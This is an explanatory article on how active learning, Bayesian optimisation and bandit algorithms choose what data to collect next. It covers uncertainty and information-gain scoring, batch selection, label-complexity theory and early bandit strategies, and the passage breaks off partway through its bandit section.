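# How models choose their next training data with active learning, Bayesian optimisation and bandit algorithms

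## What does it mean for a model to choose its training data?

Most machine-learning models learn from a dataset that somebody put together beforehand. A team collects photographs, sentences or medical records, pays people to label each one with the right answer, and fits a model to the whole set. What the model learns during training doesn't affect which examples come later. Active learning, Bayesian optimisation and bandit algorithms are three families of methods that use the model to choose its training data. They fit a model to a little data, then use its predictions to decide which piece of data to get next. They add that piece to the training data and update the model before choosing again.

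A model "chooses" its training data only in the sense that a program computes a number for each possible query, picks the query with the largest number and sends it off. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) calls such a learner "curious", qualified with "if you will", but the methods don't depend on the metaphor.

Choosing which examples to label is worth the effort when inputs are easy to collect but labels are hard to obtain. There is little need for it in spam filtering, because people mark spam in their own inboxes for free. Labelling speech takes much longer. Settles cites an estimate that annotating one minute of audio word by word takes about ten minutes, and that marking its phonemes, the individual sounds, takes nearly seven hours. Other tasks need expert labellers. Marking genes and diseases in biomedical papers, for example, often requires biologists with doctorates.

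### The query loop

Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, a textbook, writes the procedure as a few lines of pseudocode. With small changes of vocabulary the same lines cover all three families:

1. Fit a model to the data collected so far.
2. Use the model's predictions to score the candidates for the next question.
3. Ask about the candidate with the highest score, and wait for the answer.
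4. Add the candidate and its answer to the data.
5. Return to step 1, unless the budget has run out.

A *query* is a request in step 3 for one new piece of information, such as a label, an experimental result or a reward.

The model in step 1 is called the *surrogate model* because its predictions stand in for answers that nobody has obtained yet. In active learning, the surrogate is usually the intended end product, such as a classifier. In Bayesian optimisation, it is more of a tool for the search, and a chemist who has found a good compound can discard it. For a simple bandit algorithm, it may be just a tally of successes and failures.

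The *candidates* are the options the program may choose to collect data on. They may form a *pool*, a fixed set such as a hospital's archive of unlabelled scans, or a continuous range, such as the temperatures a furnace can reach. Sometimes there are only two or three candidates, which bandit researchers call *arms*, after the lever on a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

An *acquisition function* turns the surrogate's predictions into one score per candidate. It has to be quick to compute, since the program evaluates it far more often than it requests an answer. Methods differ mainly in which acquisition function they use. A rule can also choose queries without a model. Garnett points out that random search fits the same template, as a rule that ignores the data already collected. Any cleverer rule can therefore be compared with a *random baseline*, which uses the same training procedure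 and budget but draws its queries uniformly at random.

Whatever answers the queries is called the *oracle*. Its answers can be wrong, because tired radiologists mislabel scans and sensors drift, so Garnett's set-up allows each answer to be the true value plus an error. The oracle does not have to be a person. Settles describes a "robot scientist," reported by King and colleagues in 2004, that picked combinations of yeast mutant and growth medium, ran the experiments itself and recorded whether the yeast thrived. Picking experiments this way cut the cost of materials to a third of that of always running the cheapest experiment, and to a hundredth of that of running random ones.

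The last element is the *budget*, which may be measured in hours of labelling, furnace runs or patients. If it were unlimited, there would be little reason to choose which answers to get.

The loop also needs a starting point, because a model fitted to no data has no basis for choosing a query. The starting point can be a few random queries, or assumptions about the problem that are specific enough to yield predictions before the first answer arrives.

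### Scans, alloys and patients

Suppose a hospital holds 50,000 unlabelled scans and its radiologist has time to label 500. A program fits a classifier to the scans she has labelled so far, scores the rest and shows her the highest-scoring one to label next. This is active learning, and Settles lists cancer diagnosis among its uses. Success depends on how accurate the classifier is on scans that nobody has labelled, for a given number of labels, and not on whether the 500 scans she labelled show tumours.

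Settles illustrates the possible gain from choosing training data with 400 artificial points in two clusters. A classifier trained on thirty random points sorted 70 per cent of the remaining points correctly, while one trained on thirty points picked close to its current dividing line managed 90 per cent. The example probably overstates the gain, because the best straight line would get nearly 98 per cent right on clusters this far apart, so 70 per cent from thirty random points looks like an unlucky draw. The gap was smaller on a real task, telling baseball messages from hockey messages in a collection of 2,000. After thirty labels, accuracy was 81 per cent with chosen messages and 73 per cent with random ones.

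Suppose a metallurgist wants the strongest alloy she can make from five metals, and casting and testing each mixture takes a week. In Bayesian optimisation, the program predicts the strength of mixtures she has not made and proposes the next one to cast. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) mentions choosing laboratory experiments in materials and drug design among the method's applications. Only the strength of the alloy she finally recommends matters, so weak mixtures along the way are a problem only because of the time they take, and the model doesn't need to predict the strength of bad alloys accurately. The difference in strength between the alloy she recommends and the best possible one is called the *simple regret*.

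In the third case, a doctor has two treatments for the same disease and a queue of patients. Each patient is a query, but their recovery also matters. Success is therefore the total number of patients who recover, including those treated before the doctor knew much about which treatment was better. This is a bandit problem, and the *cumulative regret* is how many fewer patients recover than if the doctor had always given the better treatment.

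The conventional clinical trial has a different purpose. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) describes how researchers fix the number of patients, split them evenly at random, and analyse the results once at the end. The paper's example, a trial of a new blood-pressure drug, requires about 380 patients. In the plain version of such a trial, patients continue to receive a treatment even if early results show that it is clearly worse.

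Adapting a clinical trial to its results does not serve patients and science equally well. In simulations, Sokolova and colleagues worked out the trial design that maximised expected utility, with a penalty for each further stage of the trial. This design needed 14 to 26 patients per treatment, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but it was substantially worse at detecting a real difference between the treatments. Whether a program chose its data well therefore depends on what the data were for.

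### What a coin can teach

If one coin has come up heads once in two tosses and another has come up heads 500 times in a thousand, the sensible estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is one half for both. But we know more about the second coin.

Bayesian statistics represents this with a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, here the coin's long-run rate of heads. The distribution before any tosses is the *prior*, and the distribution after them is the *posterior*. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after *h* heads and *t* tails the posterior is the beta distribution Beta(*h* + 1, *t* + 1). For the two-toss coin that is Beta(2, 2), and the middle 95 per cent of it runs from about 0.09 to 0.91. For the thousand-toss coin it is Beta(501, 501), and the same interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.53.

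*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more data would reduce, and the two-toss coin has a lot of it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the outcome that no amount of data removes. Both coins have it, since even after a thousand tosses the next one is as unpredictable as ever. If each coin is tossed once more and lands heads, the estimated rate of heads rises from 0.50 to 0.60 for the two-toss coin, but only to 0.5005 for the thousand-toss coin. A rule that used only the prediction, which is fifty-fifty for both coins, could not distinguish the two queries, even though tossing the two-toss coin is much more informative.

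Real oracles raise the same problem. A classifier may give a scan a 50 per cent chance of showing a tumour because its training data contained nothing similar, or because the scan is so blurred that radiologists are evenly split. A label helps in the first case, but in the second the hospital pays for a label that is equally likely to be either answer. Garnett similarly points out that the prediction for a repeat measurement is more spread out than the posterior for the underlying quantity, because the repeat adds new noise. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one can observe. For example, a camera that could follow a coin's spin would turn some of the aleatoric uncertainty about the toss into epistemic uncertainty.

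A prior that treats all rates as equally likely is strange for an ordinary coin. Sokolova and colleagues argue that it is just as strange in drug trials, where it makes a response rate of 95 per cent as likely in advance as one of 50. They prefer to express a prior as a number of imaginary earlier patients, which makes its weight easy to see. A prior worth twenty patients will outweigh the data from two real ones but have little effect on the data from a thousand. The query loop starts with very little data, so its first choices depend heavily on the assumptions in its prior.

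Suppose instead that the thousand-toss coin had landed heads 520 times, and that a player earns one dollar for every head. *Exploitation* is choosing a query because its result is expected to be good, given current knowledge. In this case, that means tossing the familiar coin, which earns about 52 cents a toss against an expected 50 for the new one. *Exploration* is choosing a query for the information it may provide, which means tossing the new coin. The player should exploit if she has one toss left, but exploration looks much better if she has a thousand, because there is about a 47 per cent chance that the new coin is better. Each toss she spends learning about the new coin costs her two cents on average, but if she could learn its rate exactly and then stick with the better coin, she would expect about 60 cents a toss.

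The metallurgist faces a version of this choice, between refining her best mixture and trying something unlike it. The radiologist's program has nothing to exploit in this sense, because a label is useful only for improving the program's predictions.

Garnett follows one run of Bayesian optimisation on a function of a single variable, in which both reasons for choosing a point are easy to see. The program first measured around the best point it already had, then moved to a second promising region and hit the maximum on its seventh measurement. The data so far could not confirm that this was the maximum, so from the thirteenth measurement to the nineteenth the program measured the neglected parts of the range in case they held a higher value. The finished dataset had a disproportionate number of high values, which suited the search but would have misled anyone who took it for a random sample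 of the function.

### Where the ideas came from

Statisticians were calculating which data to collect long before machine learning existed. Garnett's history includes Smith's 1918 dissertation, on where to take measurements so that a fitted curve's predictions are as certain as possible, and Ronald Fisher's 1935 guide to experimental design, which drew on crop trials at Rothamsted. They fixed the whole design in advance, which was reasonable because a field trial takes a season and all the plots grow at once. The idea of using earlier results to guide later choices came from medicine. In 1933 William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, proposed that the share of patients on each treatment should follow the current probability that it was the better one. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) quotes his case for using "data, however meagre, as a guide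 to action". He did not think the rule was the best possible, but he hoped for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", a phrase that the statistician Don Berry recalls in the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012). Concerted work on the problem began only after Herbert Robbins reintroduced it in 1952, and hospitals have been slower than theorists to take up the approach. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) traces it back to Thompson but finds only a few highly influential examples of its use in practice.

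Bayesian optimisation began with Harold Kushner, whose papers of 1962 and 1964 used a probabilistic model of an unknown function to choose where to measure it next. He considered the ideal procedure "virtually impossible to compute". Frazier names Kushner, Žilinskas and Močkus as the founders. Garnett, drawing on Soviet journals, adds Šaltenis, who in 1971 ran such a method on a mainframe with functions of up to 32 variables. Šaltenis concluded that so much planning would be worthwhile mainly when each evaluation was itself a heavy computation. Machine-learning researchers came to queries separately. In 1988 Angluin studied learners that could request a label for any input, including ones they had made up. Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters and human annotators, but many of the images their program generated were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. Settles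 presents the methods that became standard as a way to avoid this problem. Cohn and colleagues (1994) drew real examples one at a time and decided whether each was worth labelling, while Lewis and Gale (1994) selected queries from a large pool of real examples.

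## How does active learning choose what to label?

An active learner needs a supply of candidates to label and a rule for scoring them. Most research has focused on the rules, but the supply limits what any rule can achieve.

### Invented queries, streams and pools

A program that invents its queries can request a label for any input. This works well when a machine provides the labels. In Settles's example of a robot arm, the program proposes a set of joint angles and the label is the hand's resulting position. Human annotators do worse with invented inputs, as Baum and Lang found with hybrid characters.

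In a *stream*, real examples arrive one at a time, and the program decides immediately whether to request a label for each. It can query every example whose score passes a threshold, or choose at random, with higher-scoring examples more likely to be picked. Streams suit phones and other devices with little memory, since the program doesn't have to store the examples it rejects. With a pool, such as the hospital's archive of 50,000 scans, the program can score every candidate before it picks one. Most applied work uses pools.

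A pool learner can query only examples in its pool. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studied how this limit affects the number of labels needed by classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary through the origin. If a program can invent queries, the number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed final error rate. A pool learner can nearly match this if the data meet two conditions. For every direction from the origin, there must be examples in that direction or the opposite one, and no flat slice through the origin may contain a positive share of the data. A large enough pool then holds a real example close to any query the program would have invented.

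In Sharma's construction, the number of unlabelled examples needed in the pool grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for evenly spread data. When either condition fails, a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some distributions, however big the pool is. Random labelling would take about as many.

### Scoring a candidate by its uncertainty

The simplest rules query the example whose label the classifier is least sure about. Suppose the classifier gives a scan's possible diagnoses the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, sorted from the most likely down. Three formulas turn these into a score:

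- *Least confidence* is 1 − *p*₁, and the program queries the scan with the highest value.
- *Margin* is *p*₁ − *p*₂, the lead of the top diagnosis over the runner-up, and the program queries the scan with the lowest value.
- *Entropy* is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, measured in bits, and the program queries the scan with the highest value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

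With only two possible labels, all three rules pick the candidate whose probability is closest to 0.5. With more labels they can disagree completely, as with these three scans and four possible diagnoses:

| Scan | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01, 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.46, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 1.85 |

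The margin rule picks scan 1, where two diagnoses are almost tied. Least confidence picks scan 2, and entropy picks scan 3. Margin seems the natural choice if only the top diagnosis needs to be right, because entropy also counts uncertainty among the unlikely diagnoses.

These rules, known together as *uncertainty sampling*, need only one prediction per candidate. They also work with classifiers that don't produce probabilities. A nearest-neighbour classifier can use the share of neighbours with each label, and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, can use the candidate's distance from that boundary. However, none of the three formulas can distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, as in the earlier example of the two coins.

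### Disagreement and information gain

Training several models can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In *query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, the program keeps several models that all fit the labels so far, and queries the candidate on which their predictions disagree most. The set of all models that fit these labels is the *version space*. If every query ruled out half of the remaining models, twenty labels would be enough to find the right one among a million. The original committee was two models drawn at random from the version space. Other researchers have drawn members from a posterior, or trained each member on a different random resample of the labelled data. Settles found no agreement on how large a committee should be, but two or three members have worked well.

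In a committee of two models, both members might give a tumour a probability of 0.5 for point A, while for point B one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 for both points, so both have a predictive entropy of one bit, and uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. But a label for A would not help decide which member is right, because both members consider the two possible labels equally likely. A positive label for B would make the member that gave 0.9 nine times as credible as the other.

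The *information gain* captures this difference. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

Gain(*x*) = H[*y* | *x*, D] − E_θ H[*y* | *x*, θ]

Here D is the data so far, θ stands for the parameters of one possible model, and E_θ is the average over the posterior, or over the committee that approximates it. For A, each member's prediction has an entropy of one bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For B, a prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

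Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, named the rule that maximises this quantity BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The idea of choosing data for its information about a model's parameters was decades old, but earlier methods computed it the other way round, as the expected fall in the entropy of the parameters:

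Gain(*x*) = H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | *x*, *y*, D]

Both formulas give the same number. In the example, the program starts with even odds on the two members, which is an entropy of one bit. Either label for B would shift the odds to nine to one and reduce the entropy to 0.47 bits, which is again a fall of 0.53 bits.

The rearranged formula takes much less computation, though. The older one requires a new posterior for each possible label of each candidate, which means computing 100,000 posteriors to choose one scan from the hospital's archive. The rearranged one needs only the current posterior, and it uses the entropy of a single yes-or-no label instead of the entropy of what may be millions of parameters.

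Committees can also lose this distinction if their members only cast votes. A common measure, *vote entropy*, is the entropy of the shares of votes that each label receives. Two members with predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 split their votes just as evenly as two with 0.9 and 0.1, but the information gain for the first pair is only about 0.0003 bits. Settles also describes a measure that takes the members' confidence into account, the average divergence of each member's prediction from the committee's average. It equals the information gain if the committee stands in for the posterior.

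Houlsby and colleagues tested the rules on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. Entropy sampling and vote-based committees did badly on it. On data without noise, entropy sampling is equivalent to BALD, and on many of their real datasets it performed just as well, which they took as a sign that those datasets were mostly noise-free. So BALD's advantage over simple uncertainty depends on how noisy the labels are. It also depends on the quality of the posterior, because if every committee member makes the same confident mistake, the information gain is close to zero where a label would help most. Houlsby and colleagues saw BALD occasionally choose odd points early on, possibly because the model had overfitted to very little data, and suggested picking the first few points at random.

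### Estimating the error directly

If the aim is an accurate classifier, the program could try to estimate how accurate each label would make it. *Expected error reduction*, which Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001, does this as follows. For each candidate *x* and each possible label *y*, the program adds the pair to the training data, retrains the classifier and estimates its error over the whole pool. It then averages over the labels, weighted by how likely the current classifier considers them:

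Expected error(*x*) = Σ_y P(*y* | *x*) × Error(D + (*x*, *y*))

The program queries the candidate with the lowest value. The true labels in the pool are unknown, so the retrained classifier must also estimate its own error. For instance, it counts a prediction made with probability 0.8 as a 0.2 chance of error. An overconfident classifier will therefore underestimate its errors.

For the hospital's archive, one query would take 100,000 rounds of retraining, each followed by some 50,000 predictions, or five billion predictions in all. Tasks with structured labels need far more computation. A ten-word sentence in which each word gets one of five tags has nearly ten million possible labellings. Settles suspects that this framework may require the most computation of all, and notes that researchers have mostly used it for two-class problems. To reduce the computation, some researchers score only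 a sample of the pool or retrain approximately, and a few kinds of model can be updated exactly with little computation.

The extra computation doesn't necessarily help much. Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with a method of this kind by Zhu and colleagues, which had access to the test inputs. Zhu's method needed a median of 1.4 more labels than BALD to reach the same accuracy. Houlsby and colleagues also tried choosing points to minimise the error on the labelled data alone, but the program then picked "safe" points from which it learned little.

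Another method, which takes less computation, is to estimate how much a label would change the model. Neural networks and many other classifiers learn by following a gradient, a vector that shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. *Expected gradient length* scores a candidate by the average length of the gradient that its label would produce. The score does not measure whether the change would improve the model, so an outlier can score highly just because it would move the parameters a long way.

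### Why the ten best queries make a poor batch

Requesting one label at a time, as the program has done so far, is impractical if retraining takes hours or several radiologists are waiting for work, so most real systems request labels in batches. Settles reports that filling a batch with the highest-scoring candidates is generally worse than choosing the batch at random.

Similar inputs get similar scores, so the program can choose redundant queries. If an archive holds ten nearly identical scans from one patient and one of them scores highest, the other nine will probably come next. Each scan's score is correct if it is the only query, but the program computes all ten scores before any label arrives. Suppose that point B, with its committee predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, has an exact copy whose label is drawn separately. Labelling B provides 0.53 bits, and labelling the copy then adds only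 0.21. The scores of ten copies add up to 5.3 bits, although the program needs only one bit to tell the two committee members apart.

Scoring the batch as a whole avoids counting the same information twice, but there are far too many possible batches to score them all, and approximations can reintroduce the double counting. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows that one approximation of the joint information gain reduces to a sum of individual scores, so it ignores any overlap in the information that examples provide.

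*Core-set selection*, which Sener and Savarese proposed in 2018, chooses examples that cover the pool, without using uncertainty scores. The program represents each example by its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. It then looks for a batch that minimises the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest labelled example, which is known as the *k-center* problem. A simple approximate method repeatedly adds the example that is farthest from everything chosen so far. This method passes over near-duplicates of chosen examples, because their distance is close to zero. But it can pick outliers, because they are far from everything else, and it may use labels on regions that the classifier already handles well.

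Cohen-Addad, Kunapuli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Learning with Low-Rank Structure for Data Selection* that covering local groups of points can miss the main directions in which high-dimensional data vary. They instead summarise the embeddings with a few of these directions and use that summary to set each example's probability of being sampled.

BADGE, which Ash and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines uncertainty with diversity. For each candidate, it treats the classifier's top prediction as the true label and computes the gradient for the network's last layer. Confident predictions produce short gradients. With two possible labels and the same features, the gradient for a prediction of 0.99 is a fiftieth as long as the gradient for a prediction of 0.5. The gradient's direction depends on the example's features and predicted label, so similar examples have similar gradients.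 BADGE then picks the batch one example at a time, with probabilities proportional to the squared distance between each example's gradient and the nearest one already picked. It rarely picks examples with confident predictions, because their gradients all lie close together near zero, and it rarely picks near-duplicates together.

A diverse batch can still contain examples that are unlike most of the data. Settles describes an uncertain point that lies on the classifier's boundary but far from all other examples, so its label reveals little about them. *Information density* multiplies a candidate's uncertainty score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, with the similarity raised to a power that sets how much it counts. This helps if the pool resembles the data the classifier will handle later.

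### Information that does not help predictions

BALD measures information about a model's parameters, but the hospital wants correct diagnoses. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that gaining more information about the parameters need not improve the predictions that matter. Its example uses a Gaussian process, which models an unknown function by assuming that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The goal is to predict the function between 0 and 1, but the program takes *M* measurements at the points *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on, up to *M*². As *M* grows, the measurements become so far apart that each provides separate information about the function, roughly half a bit with the paper's settings. The total information gain therefore grows without limit, while the information about the function between 0 and 1 falls towards zero.

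Real pools have the same problem in a milder form. An archive of chest scans might include a few X-rays of animals or of badly positioned patients. A classifier has had little training on such images, so its possible versions make different predictions for them and BALD scores them highly. When Bickford Smith and colleagues enlarged the pool in one experiment, BALD's accuracy fell because the larger pool contained more unusual examples. Removing irrelevant examples beforehand is only a partial solution, since an unusual scan can share features with ordinary ones and be informative about them.

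They propose the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, which measures how much a candidate's label would reduce uncertainty about the label of a random target input *x*′:

EPIG(*x*) = E_x′ [ H[*y*′ | *x*′, D] − E_y H[*y*′ | *x*′, *x*, *y*, D] ]

The targets come from the data on which the classifier will have to make predictions, and they don't need labels. If privacy rules prevent the hospital from labelling a new clinic's scans, the program can still use those scans as targets and pick queries from the old archive. If no better targets are available, it can draw them from the pool. Maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the targets' expected log loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes. EPIG is therefore a form of expected error reduction, but the program can estimate it from a committee's joint predictions without retraining for each candidate.

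*When, Where, How* (2026) adapts the criterion to tabular foundation models, which predict from labelled rows supplied as input, without retraining. The program adds the candidate row to the input with each possible label in turn and checks how the predictions for the targets change. The score is zero if no label would change any of those predictions.

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces EPIG to David MacKay, who proposed it in 1992 under the name "mean marginal information gain". *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) presents BALD and EPIG as the same measure, expected information gain, applied to the parameters in BALD and to a future input and its output in EPIG.

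*Transductive* active learning goes further and separates the inputs that the program can query from those it needs to predict. For example, an engineer may need to know how a furnace behaves at temperatures that are not yet safe to try. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, analyse the rule that picks the accessible point with the most information about all the targets together, along with a version that minimises the sum of their variances. For Gaussian processes, they prove that the variance at each target *x* after *n* queries is at most

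η²(*x*) + *C* γ(*n*) / √*n*

where η²(*x*) is the variance that would remain even if the program knew the function perfectly everywhere it can measure, *C* is a constant, and γ(*n*) is the most information about the targets that *n* accessible measurements could provide. The second term shrinks to zero for many common kinds of function, but no amount of accessible data removes the first. The proof assumes that the model's description of the function's smoothness is right and that repeated measurements have diminishing returns.

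In the simulations, the best queries often lay outside the target region. Nearby points helped when the function was smooth, because they revealed its slope and curvature, but points outside the region added nothing when the function was rough and the program could measure the targets directly. Both versions of the rule reduced uncertainty about the targets faster than uncertainty sampling did, and their advantage was larger when the target region was a smaller part of the whole range.

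All this requires knowing what the predictions are for. Houlsby and colleagues defended BALD partly by arguing that researchers may not know in advance what the test data will be or how serious different errors would be, or may want a model that serves several purposes. That seems right for a general scientific model, but a hospital that already has 50,000 of its own scans can reasonably guess what the next ones will look like.

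### Ten labels instead of a thousand

The standard example of how many labels a perfect choice of queries could save is one where a single number decides the label. Suppose that every patient with more than a certain concentration of a protein has a disease and nobody else does. The classifier has to learn this threshold accurately enough to misdiagnose at most a share ε of patients.

A passive learner labels patients at random. One safe strategy is to set the threshold at the lowest concentration it has found in an ill patient. The error is then at most ε once the learner has labelled someone in the slice just above the true threshold. This slice contains a share ε of all patients, so finding someone in it takes 1/ε random labels on average, or 1,000 labels for ε = 0.001.

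An active learner can collect 1,000 unlabelled patients and sort them by concentration. Their labels must be a run of healthy patients followed by a run of ill ones, and the change can come in any of 1,001 places, including the two ends. The learner queries the patient in the middle. If that patient is healthy, so is everyone below, and if ill, so is everyone above. Each answer halves the number of places left, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten labels are enough to infer the other 990. In general, this binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) labels to reach an error rate of ε, so an error rate of one in a million takes 20 labels instead of a million.

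Uncertainty sampling and BALD would both produce this strategy. If all positions of the threshold are equally likely, the middle patient has a predicted probability of 0.5, and because there is no noise, that patient's label provides a full bit of information. No other rule could guarantee finding the threshold with fewer than ten labels, since a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit and identifying one of 1,001 positions takes log₂ 1,001, or about 9.97, bits.

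### When theory denies the saving

A small change to the task removes most of the benefit. Suppose patients are ill only if their concentration lies between two thresholds, and this band may contain only slightly more than a fraction ε of patients. Until the program queries a patient in the band, every label is "healthy" and rules out only a small part of the range. There are about 1/ε places where the band could be, so the program may need about 1/ε labels to find it. If it were given one ill patient at the start, it could quickly find both thresholds with two binary searches.

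The *disagreement coefficient*, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures this difference. To calculate it, we take all the classifiers whose predictions differ from the best one's on at most a share *r* of the population. We then find the share of the population on which at least two of them disagree, and divide it by *r*. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all *r*. It is written θ, but is unrelated to the parameters θ above. For a single threshold, classifiers within *r* of the best one have thresholds up to *r* on either side, so they disagree on at most 2*r* of the population and the coefficient is 2. For a very narrow band, a classifier that puts the band somewhere else is wrong about only a few patients. For every patient, at least two such classifiers disagree, so the coefficient is about 1/ε.

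Dasgupta and Langford, in *A tutorial on active learning*, give the resulting label counts for a simple stream learner that queries an example only if some classifiers that fit all labels so far disagree about it. Without noise it needs on the order of

θ *d* log(1/ε)

labels, against *d*/ε for passive learning. Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is: the largest number of points that it can label in every possible combination. A single threshold has a VC dimension of 1. For flat boundaries through the centre of evenly spread data in *d* dimensions, θ is at most √*d*, so most of the saving survives. Sharma shows that it can vanish for data with heavy enough tails. If the size of the pool is fixed in advance, both the coefficient and the number of labels can rise to the order of 1/ε.

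These results are about the worst case. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, proved that without noise, any passive learning method for a class with finite VC dimension can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. The band example is consistent with this. The number of labels needed to find a particular band depends on its width but not on how precisely the program must then locate its edges, so for a small enough ε, locating them by binary search means active learning needs fewer labels overall.

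Noise is a harder problem. Suppose that the best classifier in the class has an error rate η, and that the learner must get within ε of that rate without assuming anything about where the errors fall. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) proved that in the worst case any active learner needs at least on the order of *d*η²/ε² labels. The comparable bound for passive learning is *d*η/ε². If the best classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the learner may be wrong 11 per cent of the time, the bounds are 100*d* labels for active learning and 1,000*d* for passive learning, ignoring constants. Halving ε quadruples both numbers, whereas in the noise-free binary search it adds only one label.

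The proof uses one very common input with an obvious label and *d* − 1 rare inputs whose labels are close to coin flips. Finding out which way a coin with a small bias γ leans takes on the order of 1/γ² tosses, and choosing queries cleverly doesn't reduce that number. The active learner saves labels only by skipping the common input, which accounts for the factor of η.

For years it was unclear whether active learners could always achieve even this saving. The proven bounds on label counts included the disagreement coefficient as a multiplier, so with η = 0.1 a coefficient of ten would cancel the benefit. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarises the earlier work as showing that without assumptions about the labels, active learning "cannot, in general, significantly outperform passive learning". *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*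 (Hanneke, 2025) then removed the coefficient from the leading term of the label count, showing that every class of classifiers benefits by a factor proportional to η. This does not restore the exponential saving, and the benefit shrinks as the best classifier's error rate rises.

Stronger results need assumptions about the noise. Tsybakov's noise condition, a common assumption, limits how many inputs can have nearly random labels. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proved that under this condition, active learning always needs asymptotically fewer labels than passive learning for a class with finite VC dimension.

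Another option is to let the classifier decline to answer. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a learner that queries whatever it is uncertain about can get stuck on inputs whose labels are nearly random. If 50.1 per cent of patients with a particular scan have a tumour, it takes on the order of a million labels to establish that most of them do, but guessing wrongly raises the error rate on those scans by only 0.2 percentage points. The algorithm in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) abstains only on inputs like these, which lets it use exponentially fewer labels than passive learning or active learning without abstention. The hospital would have to send such scans to a radiologist.

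## How do bandit algorithms balance exploration and exploitation?

The doctor with two treatments faces a *stochastic bandit* problem, in which a player has *K* arms and *T* rounds. In each round the player pulls one arm and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, which is fixed but unknown to the player. The player doesn't see what rewards the other arms would have given, just as a doctor who gives a patient one treatment doesn't find out whether the other would have worked.

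Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines the cumulative regret after *T* rounds as

R(*T*) = μ\* *T* − Σ μ(*a*ₜ)

where μ(*a*) is the mean reward of arm *a*, μ\* is the highest of these means, and *a*ₜ is the arm pulled in round *t*. The formula uses mean rewards instead of actual ones, so good or bad luck on a particular pull doesn't count.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give nothing. Each pull of B adds 0.1 to the regret, whether or not it gives a reward. Choosing at random for 10,000 rounds leads to an average regret of 500. An algorithm can only do better by pulling B less often, but it has to pull B sometimes to collect evidence that B is worse.

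### Why pure exploitation fails

A *greedy* player tries each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward. The chance that A fails on its first pull and B pays on its first is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case, A's average is 0 and B's can never fall to 0 because B has already paid once, so the player pulls B forever. This alone makes the expected regret at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds.

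*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes this kind of failure to partial feedback. If the player saw both arms' rewards in every round, A's average would soon recover from one bad result. But a greedy player stops choosing A, so it never collects the data that would correct A's average.

More data at the start makes lock-in less likely but doesn't prevent it. Theorists had believed for decades that greedy algorithms fail in general, but Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, say they knew of no general proof before their own. They model customers who read all earlier reviews of two products and then buy one. Nobody buys the less promising product just to inform later customers, so there is a positive probability that almost everyone buys the worse one. Customers who are pessimistic about products with few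 reviews do no better, however pessimistic they are. But a small share of optimists greatly reduces regret, because they try the neglected product and everyone else reads their reviews.

### Exploring on a fixed schedule

The simplest remedy is *explore-then-commit*. The player pulls each arm *N* times, then pulls the arm with the highest average reward in all remaining rounds. The difficulty is choosing *N*. With arms A and B and 10,000 rounds, *N* = 100 leaves about an 8 per cent chance of committing to B, and the expected regret is about 85. With *N* = 1,000 the player almost certainly commits to A, but the thousand pulls of B add 100 to the regret. The best *N* is about 280, which gives an expected regret of about 36.

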